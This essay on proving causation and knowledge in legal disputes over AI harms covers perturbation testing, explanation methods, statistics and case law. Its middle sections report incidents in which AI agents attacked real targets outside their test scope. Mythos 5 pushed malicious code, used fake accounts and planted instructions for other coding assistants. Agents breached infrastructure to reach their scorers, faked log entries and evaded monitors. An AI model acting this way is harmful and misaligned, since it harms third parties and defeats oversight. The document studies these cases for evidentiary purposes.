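A claimant who shows that a company was careless may still have to explain why its component produced a particular output. The cooperative, for instance, would want to know what made the trading component place the fake orders. It will not learn this from the weights, but an expert with a working copy can run the component again on altered inputs and see what changes. Bathaee expected such probing to yield a loose ranking of variables at best. For a single output, the expert can often do better by finding particular changes to the inputs that would have altered the result. Probing is much less useful for showing the component's aim.

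### Running the component again

In the wheat case, an expert might proceed like this:

1. Freeze the version. The expert takes the kind of snapshot that Bathaee recommends, with the weights and settings from that afternoon.
2. Reproduce the output. The expert feeds in the order book (the list of open offers to buy and sell) as it stood just before the fake orders. If the component does not place them again, something is missing from the records.
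3. Change one input. Suppose that the order book held offers to buy 400 contracts. The expert raises this to 2,000 and leaves everything else alone.
4. Repeat the run with other values, and then with other inputs, such as the latest price.
5. Compare each result with the original.

Suppose the fake orders disappear whenever there are offers to buy more than 900 contracts. The expert can then testify that the component would not have placed the orders if demand had been stronger. This result is consistent with a component that had learned to push the price down, because large sell orders move the price most when demand is weak. But it is also consistent with one that had only learned that orders are easier to cancel unfilled when few people are buying. Changing the inputs can't distinguish between the two, because both would respond in the same way.

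The second step is difficult for a component that interacts with people. Its later orders depended on how other traders reacted to its earlier ones, and nobody can rerun those reactions. The expert can use the recorded data to reproduce each decision separately, but needs a simulated market to find out what would have happened after a different first order. The firm's lawyers will ask how closely that simulation resembles the real market.

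### Matched pairs

Researchers tested human decision-makers by changing inputs long before they tested software this way. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names drew about 50 percent more calls than those with typically black names. An employer would have noticed the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so the researchers had to compare averages. A learned component can process the same résumé twice without the first run affecting the second, so an investigator can change only the name and compare the two outputs directly.

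Suppose that an expert submits 1,000 résumés to a hiring tool, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In 945 pairs the result is the same. In 40 pairs only the man advances, and in 15 only the woman does. If the name had no systematic effect, the 55 mismatched pairs would split roughly evenly. The usual test statistic is

(40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) ≈ 3.4,

and chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand such experiments. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same input, the expert has also found 55 individual résumés for which the name alone decided the outcome.

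Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's abandoned résumé tool had marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. An expert who changes only the applicant's name would miss that. If the expert also changes the college, the employer can object that the two applicants no longer have the same qualifications. More runs will not settle this, because the dispute is about which differences between a man and a woman the law should ignore.

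### Counterfactual explanations and importance scores

An applicant who has been refused a loan may care less about averages than about what would have got it approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies answer that question directly, for example by telling the applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough. To find such an answer, a program searches for an altered application *x*′ that minimises

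λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *x* is the real application, *f* is the component's score, *y*′ is the score needed for approval, *d* measures how far the altered application is from the real one, and λ sets how much a miss on the score matters. The company need not reveal or understand any weights. But somebody has to choose *d*, and so decide whether an extra £5,000 of income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment. There may also be dozens of valid answers, and a company that reports only one can pick the least embarrassing.

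Changing one input at a time can fail to show why a decision was made. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than £20,000 or has missed a payment in the past year. It will refuse an applicant who earns £18,000 and has missed a payment. Raising only the income or removing only the missed payment would not change the decision. An expert who tested only those changes would report that neither fact mattered, even though each was enough for a refusal.

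Feature-importance scores are meant to handle such overlaps. One popular method, SHAP, starts from a reference applicant, here one with neither problem. It then adds the real applicant's features in every possible order and averages the difference each makes. Under the lender's rule, whichever problem is added first causes the refusal and the other makes no difference, so each scores ½. If a second lender refuses only people who have both problems, whichever problem is added second causes the refusal, so each again scores ½.

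| Change to the application | Lender refuses for either problem | Lender refuses only for both |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher income only** | Refused | Approved |
| **No missed payment only** | Refused | Approved |
| **Both changes** | Approved | Approved |
| **Importance score of each problem** | ½ | ½ |

The scores are all ½, although one applicant would have to solve both problems and the other only one. A lawyer who used that score to answer the but-for question would be wrong about one of the lenders.

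An expert can find overlaps between inputs by changing several at once, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations of all sizes.

Importance scores can also mislead because the methods that produce them alter inputs in ways that create applicants unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this weakness in two common methods. They built models that discriminated when an application looked real and switched to a harmless rule when it looked artificial. The harmless features then received high importance scores. A dishonest lender could do the same, so an expert should also test the model with pairs of realistic applications.

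### The cost of randomness

Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same input may lead to harm in one run and not in the next. If the company recorded the random numbers, an expert may be able to reproduce the run exactly. Otherwise the expert has to compare rates, which takes many more runs. To tell a harm rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, the number needed in each condition is about

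*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, *n* is about 430 runs per condition. The expert has to run both the original and the altered version that many times, so if each run of an agent costs $50, testing a single change would cost $43,000. Distinguishing rates of 5 and 7.5 percent would take about 1,470 runs per condition.

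Finding a big effect takes far fewer runs. If a change takes the rate from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero, 25 runs of each version are plenty. However, an expert who tries many changes will find some that seem to matter only by chance. With twenty changes that have no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, so a court should ask how many changes the expert tried and which ones worked.

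### Local answers and inside access

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that courts mostly need local explanations, which have to be right only near the case in dispute. Judges who ask a person to explain a decision want to know which factors mattered, whether changing one would have changed the result, and why similar cases came out differently. They do not ask about the person's neurons, and the paper argues that they have no more reason to ask about the flow of bits through a computer. If a bank says it refused a loan because of the applicant's income, raising the income in that application should change the decision.

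They would also ask for an explanation only when a decision affected somebody else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. That limits the burden of providing explanations, but opacity can hide the signs that would raise suspicion.

Their argument answers one of Bathaee's objections, that a general ranking of variables would not help a defendant who complains that postcode affected their sentence. An expert can rerun that defendant's file with a different postcode without knowing where postcode ranks overall. The defendant still has to reach discovery, and under *Washington v. Davis* a changed score would not prove that anybody meant to discriminate.

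Local answers are less useful to someone who wants to know what a system might do next. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. Suppose one possible input in a billion triggers a dangerous response. A million random queries would have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input make a dangerous output more likely, and use them to guide the search. The auditor can also retrain a copy slightly to see whether this brings out a hidden dangerous ability. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

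Companies worry that such access would leak their secrets. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest supervised work on the company's premises, software that runs an auditor's tests without releasing the weights, and legal duties of confidentiality. These measures seem reasonable for auditing a powerful general-purpose model but would be excessive for most loan disputes. The applicant in such a dispute needs only a few reruns of the right version of the model, though an expert may need inside access to confirm the version.

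### The UK replay study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applied these methods to a far more complicated system after Claude Mythos 5 went outside the scope of its July 2026 test. The test was a hacking exercise that required the model to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and planted instructions to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack failed. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI said in an August report, quoted by the software developer Willison, that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that they were real.

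In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the run. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then made up to sixteen clarifying edits. Some edits removed details that the model had cited as signs of a fictional maintainer. Others stated that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, or that the attack would affect real people.

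The researchers let the model continue its task from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 per model.

The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack but did not change its behavior. After about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all sixteen, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. By the 3/*n* rule, the model could hold back up to about 12 percent of the time.

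The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and the attacks fell to 3 runs in 25. The section also repeated the reasons for the prohibition, which were that the targets were real and out of scope. The model had already received that information in the other sixteen clarifications with no visible effect, so the explicit prohibition made a large difference. Such a prohibition would normally appear in a model's original instructions, and the model might disobey it less often there than these results suggest.

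Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But the result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

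Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios to see whether the incident was isolated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1 percent for the other four. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the reasons given in their written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, so a low rate was not always a sign of restraint.

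Signs that the models recognised a test complicate these figures in two ways. A model that believes its situation is fake may behave worse than it would in a real one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident. A model that suspects its good behaviour is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, but when asked afterwards what the run was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. Anthropic's later models showed much more awareness of being tested and attacked much less, and the researchers could not tell whether those models had improved or had become better at spotting the test. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues deliberately built a model that behaved differently under examination, but the models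 here may have come to do so without anyone intending it.

### Would the replay prove knowledge or motive?

If a human hacker admitted that an attack would hurt a real person and then carried it out, a jury would readily infer knowledge. The inference is weaker for Mythos 5 because its answers and attacks came from separate runs. Both kinds of run started from the same summary, but the attacking runs did not contain the answers. The answers show that the model could reach the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but not that it did so while attacking. Across the models, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

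The replays also used altered summaries, so they show what Mythos 5 would have done had the facts been clearer. A court would ask what was known in July. Someone who honestly mistakes a loaded gun for a stage prop does not knowingly shoot anybody, even if we can prove he would have fired had he known. So the study is poor evidence that the model "knew" during the incident that its target was real, though it is good evidence that correcting the mistake alone would not have stopped the attack.

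There is better evidence that the mistake was convenient. When researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. In 90 percent of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified were for the conclusion that the target was simulated.

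The model also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as an attack progressed. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, assess what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime. The new information counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and supported a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but acknowledge that they don't know enough about the training to establish this.

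A pattern of bad arguments is not quite wilful blindness, which requires a deliberate step to avoid the truth, though a prosecutor might compare the two. The accused would also have to be a person or a company, and an experiment from October cannot show what anybody at Anthropic or the institute knew in July. The experiment would be much stronger evidence against a company that read the study and then gave Mythos 5 the same freedom.

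### Using written reasoning to infer motive

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run such replays because OpenAI had restricted access to the experimental model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, the working notes that a model produces before it acts. They had to infer motives from what the agents had written.

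They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and classified their motives, allowing more than one per agent. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the program that would score their test, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Sixty-six wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents. About 60 percent seemed to be mainly after the scoring program and about 30 percent mainly after solutions or records, though METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate.

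The written reasoning is more direct evidence of knowledge. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If a human intruder had written that beforehand, it would nearly prove that he knew he lacked permission.

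There is some reason to think the agents were candid. They worked hard to disguise their actions because they believed an automated scorer would check them, but they made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, as if they did not expect anyone to read it.

The record of their actions is less trustworthy. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which the log showed one command while the system ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but they could not rule out subtler fakes. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the attackers. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious code change an innocent description.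 A defence lawyer would point out that the investigators did not have time to check the tally of motives in detail.

METR also offers an explanation that a replay could test. The benchmark designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Checking how much this mattered would require giving the same model only solvable tasks and measuring how often it still cheated. The transcripts alone make the explanation plausible but cannot show how many agents would have behaved differently with solvable tasks.

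### Is the reasoning faithful?

All this assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour. Researchers test that assumption by changing the model's inputs. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

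Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the experiments show that a model's failure to mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor had no effect. If a hiring agent's notes never mention an applicant's sex, an expert still needs matched pairs to find out whether sex affected the decision.

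Statements that do appear in a model's reasoning can be better evidence, particularly when the task is hard. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning that a model needs in order to reach one. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without notes, but it probably cannot organise a two-day intrusion without writing down a plan. So the Hugging Face transcripts are good evidence that the agents planned to get in, and somewhat weaker evidence of why they wanted to.

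A model's reasoning can also mislead a reader even when it reflects what produced the behaviour. Mythos 5's statement that its target was simulated may have been part of what led to the attack, but it rested on bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A judge who read only the reasoning could make the same mistake.

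Some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning, written by another model, and this could mislead a court. In the UK replays, 15 to 45 percent of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue the task. The researchers believe that the summarising model was refusing to summarise. A lawyer who had only the summaries might tell a jury that Mythos 5 had recognised the wrongdoing and refused to take part.

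A model's outputs can't replace a full record of its reasoning. In April 2026, AISI reported that another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. A company that kept only the outputs would have lost the evidence that they were misleading.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network as it runs, to try to avoid relying on what the model writes. To find out whether a model recognised a test, they might record its internal activity on many texts about tests and many about real events, and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. They could then check for that pattern in the disputed run. Finding it would show only a correlation, so they would next suppress the pattern and run the model again. If the model then behaved worse,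 its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Suppressing a pattern is the same method as changing an input, applied further inside the system.

The developer can record every number in the component's internal state, so in that sense the state is fully observable. But nobody has a reliable way to translate those numbers into statements such as "the maintainer is a real person".

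Researchers have built tools that attempt such translations, and even a tool that sometimes makes mistakes can help an investigator decide what to test next. If a translation of Mythos 5's internal activity mentioned a real victim at the moment of the attack, the investigator would have good reason to suppress the activity behind it and replay the run. The translation alone would be a poor basis for finding that Mythos 5 knew the victim was real, because a mistaken translation could look the same as an accurate one.

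The wheat component produces no written notes, so the cooperative's expert would have only its inputs, outputs and internal activity to study. The expert might find a pattern that seems to track how other traders will react to an order, suppress it, and see whether the fake orders stop. If they did, that would be better evidence of purpose than anything in the order book. But the firm's expert would ask how anyone knows that the pattern represents those reactions rather than, say, the chance that an order will be filled, and could probably show that the two nearly always rise and fall together.

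## Tracing a harm to a human decision, and who must prove it

Even if the expert established that the wheat component placed its fake orders to influence other traders, the cooperative could recover its $2 million only by connecting those orders to something a person did. It could blame the data the developer chose, the objective of maximum profit, the lack of any penalty for cancelled orders, or the firm's decision to let the component trade without approval. For each choice, the court would ask whether the cooperative would have kept its money if the person had chosen differently.

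### Why the alternative is hard to establish

The developer's decisions are the hardest to link to the loss, because nobody ever trained the component that the cooperative says the developer should have trained. Training it now would not settle the question, because two runs with the same data and objective can, by chance, produce components that behave differently. At best, an expert can say how often a component trained with a penalty would have placed fake orders.

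Some design choices leave a much clearer trail. Fernández Llorca and colleagues imagine a street-cleaning robot that hits a baby's stroller parked in front of an advertising banner of similar colours. One of their possible explanations is a recent update to the robot's vision software, which raised the confidence score that counts as detecting an obstacle. Suppose that the network gave the stroller a score of 0.55 and that the update had raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. An expert could restore the old threshold, replay the camera images and check whether the robot stops. Nobody could say why the network produced 0.55, but the collision would trace back to a person who changed one number. (That person may not have been careless, since the earlier version had left many areas uncleaned.)

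Claimants must often prove what people would have done as well as what the software would have done. Suppose that the wheat firm skipped a test that had an 80 percent chance of exposing the fake orders. If it had seen them, there is a 70 percent chance that the firm would have delayed the launch to fix the component, and a 90 percent chance that the fix would have worked. The chance that the test would have saved the cooperative is then

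0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50,

although each step was quite likely. English law helps with the middle step. Under *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a medical case from the 1990s, a defendant cannot escape by arguing that it would have gone on to make a second careless mistake. If any careful firm would have delayed the launch, the 0.7 drops out and the chance rises to 0.72.

Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that talk of autonomous black boxes distracts from the more ordinary problem that many people contribute to the same harm. She prefers to call such harm "AI-mediated" rather than caused by AI, and warns that courts may otherwise overlook the link between human conduct and a system's output. This correction is useful, but a court would still have to determine which of those people could have prevented the harm.

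A large number of contributors does not defeat the but-for test by itself, because a harm can have many but-for causes. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, discuss the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Uber's developers had disabled the car's collision-avoidance function because it interfered with the computer's control, and the safety driver did not notice the pedestrian. A structural causal model writes each event as a function of the events that bring it about. A very simple one for this crash would be

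crash = *p* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*),

where *p* is 1 if a pedestrian is crossing, *a* is 1 if collision avoidance is on, and *d* is 1 if the driver is watching the road. With *p* = 1 and the others at zero, the result is a crash. Changing either *a* or *d* to 1 prevents it, so the developers' choice and the driver's inattention were both but-for causes, assuming that either precaution would have stopped the car in time.

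The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have been enough alone. Suppose the developer's data had taught the component to place fake orders, and the firm then carelessly retrained it in a way that would have taught it the same thing. Both companies could truthfully say the cooperative would have lost its money anyway. English courts can avoid this result by asking whether each company materially contributed to the damage. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that this rule applies only when the conduct of several wrongdoers, taken together, was a but-for cause. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce saw no reason the rule could not apply to AI.

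### The probability of causation

Sometimes nobody can reconstruct the particular accident but somebody knows how often such accidents happen. Suppose that a component harms 5 people per million uses without a certain safeguard and 2 per million with it. Of every five people harmed without the safeguard, three would have been unharmed with it. The probability that the missing safeguard caused a particular victim's harm is therefore

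(5 − 2) / 5 = 60 percent,

which is enough when a claimant must show that something is more likely than not. If the rate with the safeguard is 3 per million, the probability is (5 − 3)/5 = 40 percent, and the claim fails. In general, if *r*₁ is the rate without the safeguard and *r*₀ the rate with it, the probability is (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*₁. It exceeds one half only if the omission more than doubled the risk, a threshold that some American courts have used in cases about drugs and chemicals.

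The calculation assumes that the two rates come from comparable uses. If the developer measured 5 injuries per million without the safeguard in private homes and 2 per million with it in hospitals, the safeguard may have made no difference. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard causes no injuries itself. If it would have prevented all five original injuries but caused two new ones, the omission was responsible for all five, so 60 percent is a minimum. The calculation also treats the victim as typical. If the victim is a child, and the rates for children are 10 per million without the safeguard and 1 per million with it, the relevant probability is 90 percent.

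Rates this low are hard to measure. Suppose an expert observes a million uses of each version and counts five injuries without the safeguard and two with it. If the safeguard had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 45 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop from 5 to 2 injuries per million uses, the expert would need about 6 million uses of each version. Only the developer is likely to have records on that scale.

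Even if the figures are perfectly accurate, the all-or-nothing rule makes the developer pay too much or too little. The table shows totals per million uses without the safeguard, assuming each injury costs $100,000.

| Injuries per million with the safeguard | Probability of causation | Harm due to the omission | Developer pays if victims must show more than 50 percent | Developer pays in proportion to the probability |
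|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 60% | $300,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| **3** | 40% | $200,000 | Nothing | $200,000 |

Under proportional payment, the developer pays the right total, but no victim receives full compensation, not even those whom the safeguard would have saved. Courts have generally been reluctant to award damages this way for physical injury.

### Evidence about a component that nobody built

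Retraining is the most direct way to find out what a different design choice would have done. The cooperative's expert might train ten wheat components as the developer did and ten more with a penalty for cancelled orders. If nine of the first ten place fake orders in a simulated market and only one of the others does, the missing penalty probably mattered. A gap this wide would occur by chance about once in a thousand such experiments, and the probability of causation would be (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or 89 percent. At $20,000 a run, the twenty runs would cost $400,000, a fifth of what the cooperative lost. For a large language model that costs $100 million to train, even one run would be too expensive. An expert could instead train a copy of the finished model a little further with the penalty, but that would show only whether the developer could have repaired the model, not how it would have turned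 out with the penalty from the start.

If the complaint is about data, the expert can use data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples affected a component without retraining it. One common method calculates how the weights would shift if a single example disappeared. The estimated shift is

(1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹*g*,

where *n* is the number of examples, *g* is the slope of the training error for that example, and *H* describes how sharply the average error curves around the final weights.

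Suppose a model has a single weight, and training sets it to the average of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, which is 2. With squared error (halved, by convention), *H* is 1 and the slope for the last example is 2 − 6 = −4. The method estimates that removing the 6 would shift the weight by −4/5, to 1.2. The true average of the remaining numbers is 1, so the estimated shift is in the right direction but too small. In a model this simple, the error becomes negligible as the data grow. In a neural network, *H* is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it, and the estimates can differ considerably from the results of retraining.

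The method is still a low-effort way to decide what to investigate. If it ranked a convicted spoofer's old orders among the most influential records in the wheat developer's data, the expert could retrain the component without them. The cooperative could also ask the developer why nobody had filtered them out. But the expert cannot use data attribution to test a complaint about the objective or a missing order limit, since neither is a training example.

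Comparing versions takes less work than retraining because both versions already exist. If a developer adds a safeguard in March and injuries fall in April, the safeguard may have caused the drop, but the developer probably changed other things in the same update, and the users may have changed too. Running both versions on the same recorded inputs removes the difference in users. American federal courts do not admit evidence of a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, partly to avoid discouraging improvements, but they may admit it for other purposes.

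Logs take even less effort to produce and are the best evidence of what happened, but they contain no evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Engineers must also decide in advance what to record. Kacianka and colleagues suggest drawing the causal model first, then making sure the system logs every variable an investigator would need. For the Uber car, that means recording whether collision avoidance was on and where the driver was looking. They describe the driver as focused on monitoring the system, but federal investigators concluded in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone, and footage from a camera facing her was important evidence of this. Without the footage, it would have been hard to tell whether she was watching the system or her phone, which makes a large difference to who seems to be at fault.

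### Three imagined accidents

Fernández Llorca and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission, asked how much an expert could establish if the defendant cooperated fully and handed over documents, data and logs. They worked through hypothetical accidents involving the cleaning robot, a delivery drone and a school robot.

The expert in the stroller case could find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects. If the raw camera data looked normal, the expert could also rule out interference with the sensors. But the logs might not rule out that someone had left the stroller's brake off and it had rolled into the robot's path. The manufacturer might add that the robot would have stopped if the light had been slightly different.

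Suppose a drone hits a child who runs towards it as it lands. If the drone's software keeps a list of moving obstacles, an expert can check the list to find out whether the software failed to detect the child or detected the child but failed to react. Some drones might instead use a single neural network that turns camera images directly into rotor commands. Such a network keeps no list, so the expert may be unable to tell which failure occurred.

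The school robot adapts to the children who use it, and in one scenario a child becomes so attached to it that they develop a psychological illness. The expert would have to work out how months of interaction changed the robot's behaviour, and then rule out other influences on the child. Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof.

The examples of the school robot and the single-network drone support that conclusion better than the stroller example does. A civil claimant only has to show that the robot's failure was the more likely explanation, not exclude every alternative. The point about the light doesn't help the manufacturer much either, because a driver who hits a pedestrian at dusk has still caused the injury even if he would have braked at noon. An expert who can rerun the vision software with different banners behind the stroller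 could strengthen the case further. The study is also a thought experiment, so it identifies obstacles but cannot show how often real claims fail because of them.

### When a person acts between the output and the harm

A component's output often causes harm only because somebody acts on it, but that person's act does not always count as an intervening cause. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's example of software that reads medical scans. The developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, would cause harm, and would be hard for radiologists to detect. In that case, the developer should also have expected that a radiologist might miss an error.

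A suicide is harder to attribute to a chatbot's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal court in Florida considered a mother's claims against the company, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was fourteen when he died in February 2024. He had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, for about ten months, and had exchanged messages with one of them moments before his death. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard, so the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true.

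The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. In Florida, such a duty can arise when someone takes custody and control of another person, as a hospital does, and the judge found no authority for extending this to a company that controls an app. She instead found a duty because the defendants had released a product that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

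The judge also considered the decisions that shaped the app. The mother complained that it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. According to the order, the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". At a trial, the mother would have needed evidence linking each alleged defect to the conversations, and some links would have been weaker than others. For example, the app was rated suitable for children of twelve and over until August 2024, so an age check that merely enforced the rating would have let Sewell in.

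In her complaint about the lack of warnings, she alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the dangers. She could testify to that herself, and nobody would need to examine the model.

The claim against Google shows why a but-for link is not enough. The mother alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's computing services, but the same could be said of the electricity supply. She also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had tailored its services to Character.AI, and that Google's own researchers had identified the dangers. Together these allegations were enough for the claim to continue.

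The case did not go to trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. The court then dismissed the case, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case. The dismissal left open whether the app's design had caused the death. The evidence would have been disputed, since Sewell's therapist, who did not know about the app, had blamed social media for his difficulties. Statistics might not have resolved the question either, because teenagers who are already unhappy may be more likely to use such apps.

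A developer might also argue that the component's own output was the intervening cause. In response, the Taskforce compares the component to a child, whose acts do not usually break the chain of causation even when deliberate. An adult who leaves a child alone with matches can still be liable for the fire. The comparison suits a trading firm that left its component unsupervised better than it suits the developer of a general-purpose model, because other companies may have adapted that model and put it to uses the developer never chose.

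### Missing records and unanswerable questions in English law

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted for the Taskforce by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not binding, but courts and lawyers have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

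The statement treats a lack of records differently from a lack of scientific knowledge. If evidence is missing because a company breached its duty, a judge can view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the company's critically. The rule comes from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, in which a seaman's hearing was damaged and his employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. A court could treat a developer the same way if it should have logged a component's inputs but did not. The statement also says experts should be able to fill many gaps by experiment. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the statement regards the difficulties of proof as no more severe than in cases without AI.

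That seems right when an expert can rerun the component, but too optimistic when the dispute is about its training. APIL, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, made a similar criticism of the draft. It wanted more attention to errors with no obvious human fault, such as those caused by defective training data.

If the cause is beyond scientific knowledge, a court might extend *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*. The claimants had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that a claimant need only show that an employer had materially increased the risk.

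The Taskforce thinks a black box might justify a similar approach, but the comparison is imperfect. The *Fairchild* claimants knew that asbestos had made them ill and that their employers had been careless with it. The cooperative might not know whether carelessness had anything to do with its loss. Investigators can also answer some questions about a component by retraining it, so the obstacle is often cost rather than the limits of science. Even if a court extended the rule, the cooperative might not recover its full loss. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, and Parliament reversed that decision only for mesothelioma.

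Another English rule means the victim doesn't have to identify the right company. Some duties are non-delegable, so whoever owes them remains liable even if someone else does the work. A hospital trust that uses a developer's diagnostic software therefore cannot defend a claim from an injured patient by blaming the developer. Mills & Reeve add that the trust can then claim a contribution from the developer, so the two organisations that have the contracts and records dispute whose mistake it was.

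### The European presumptions

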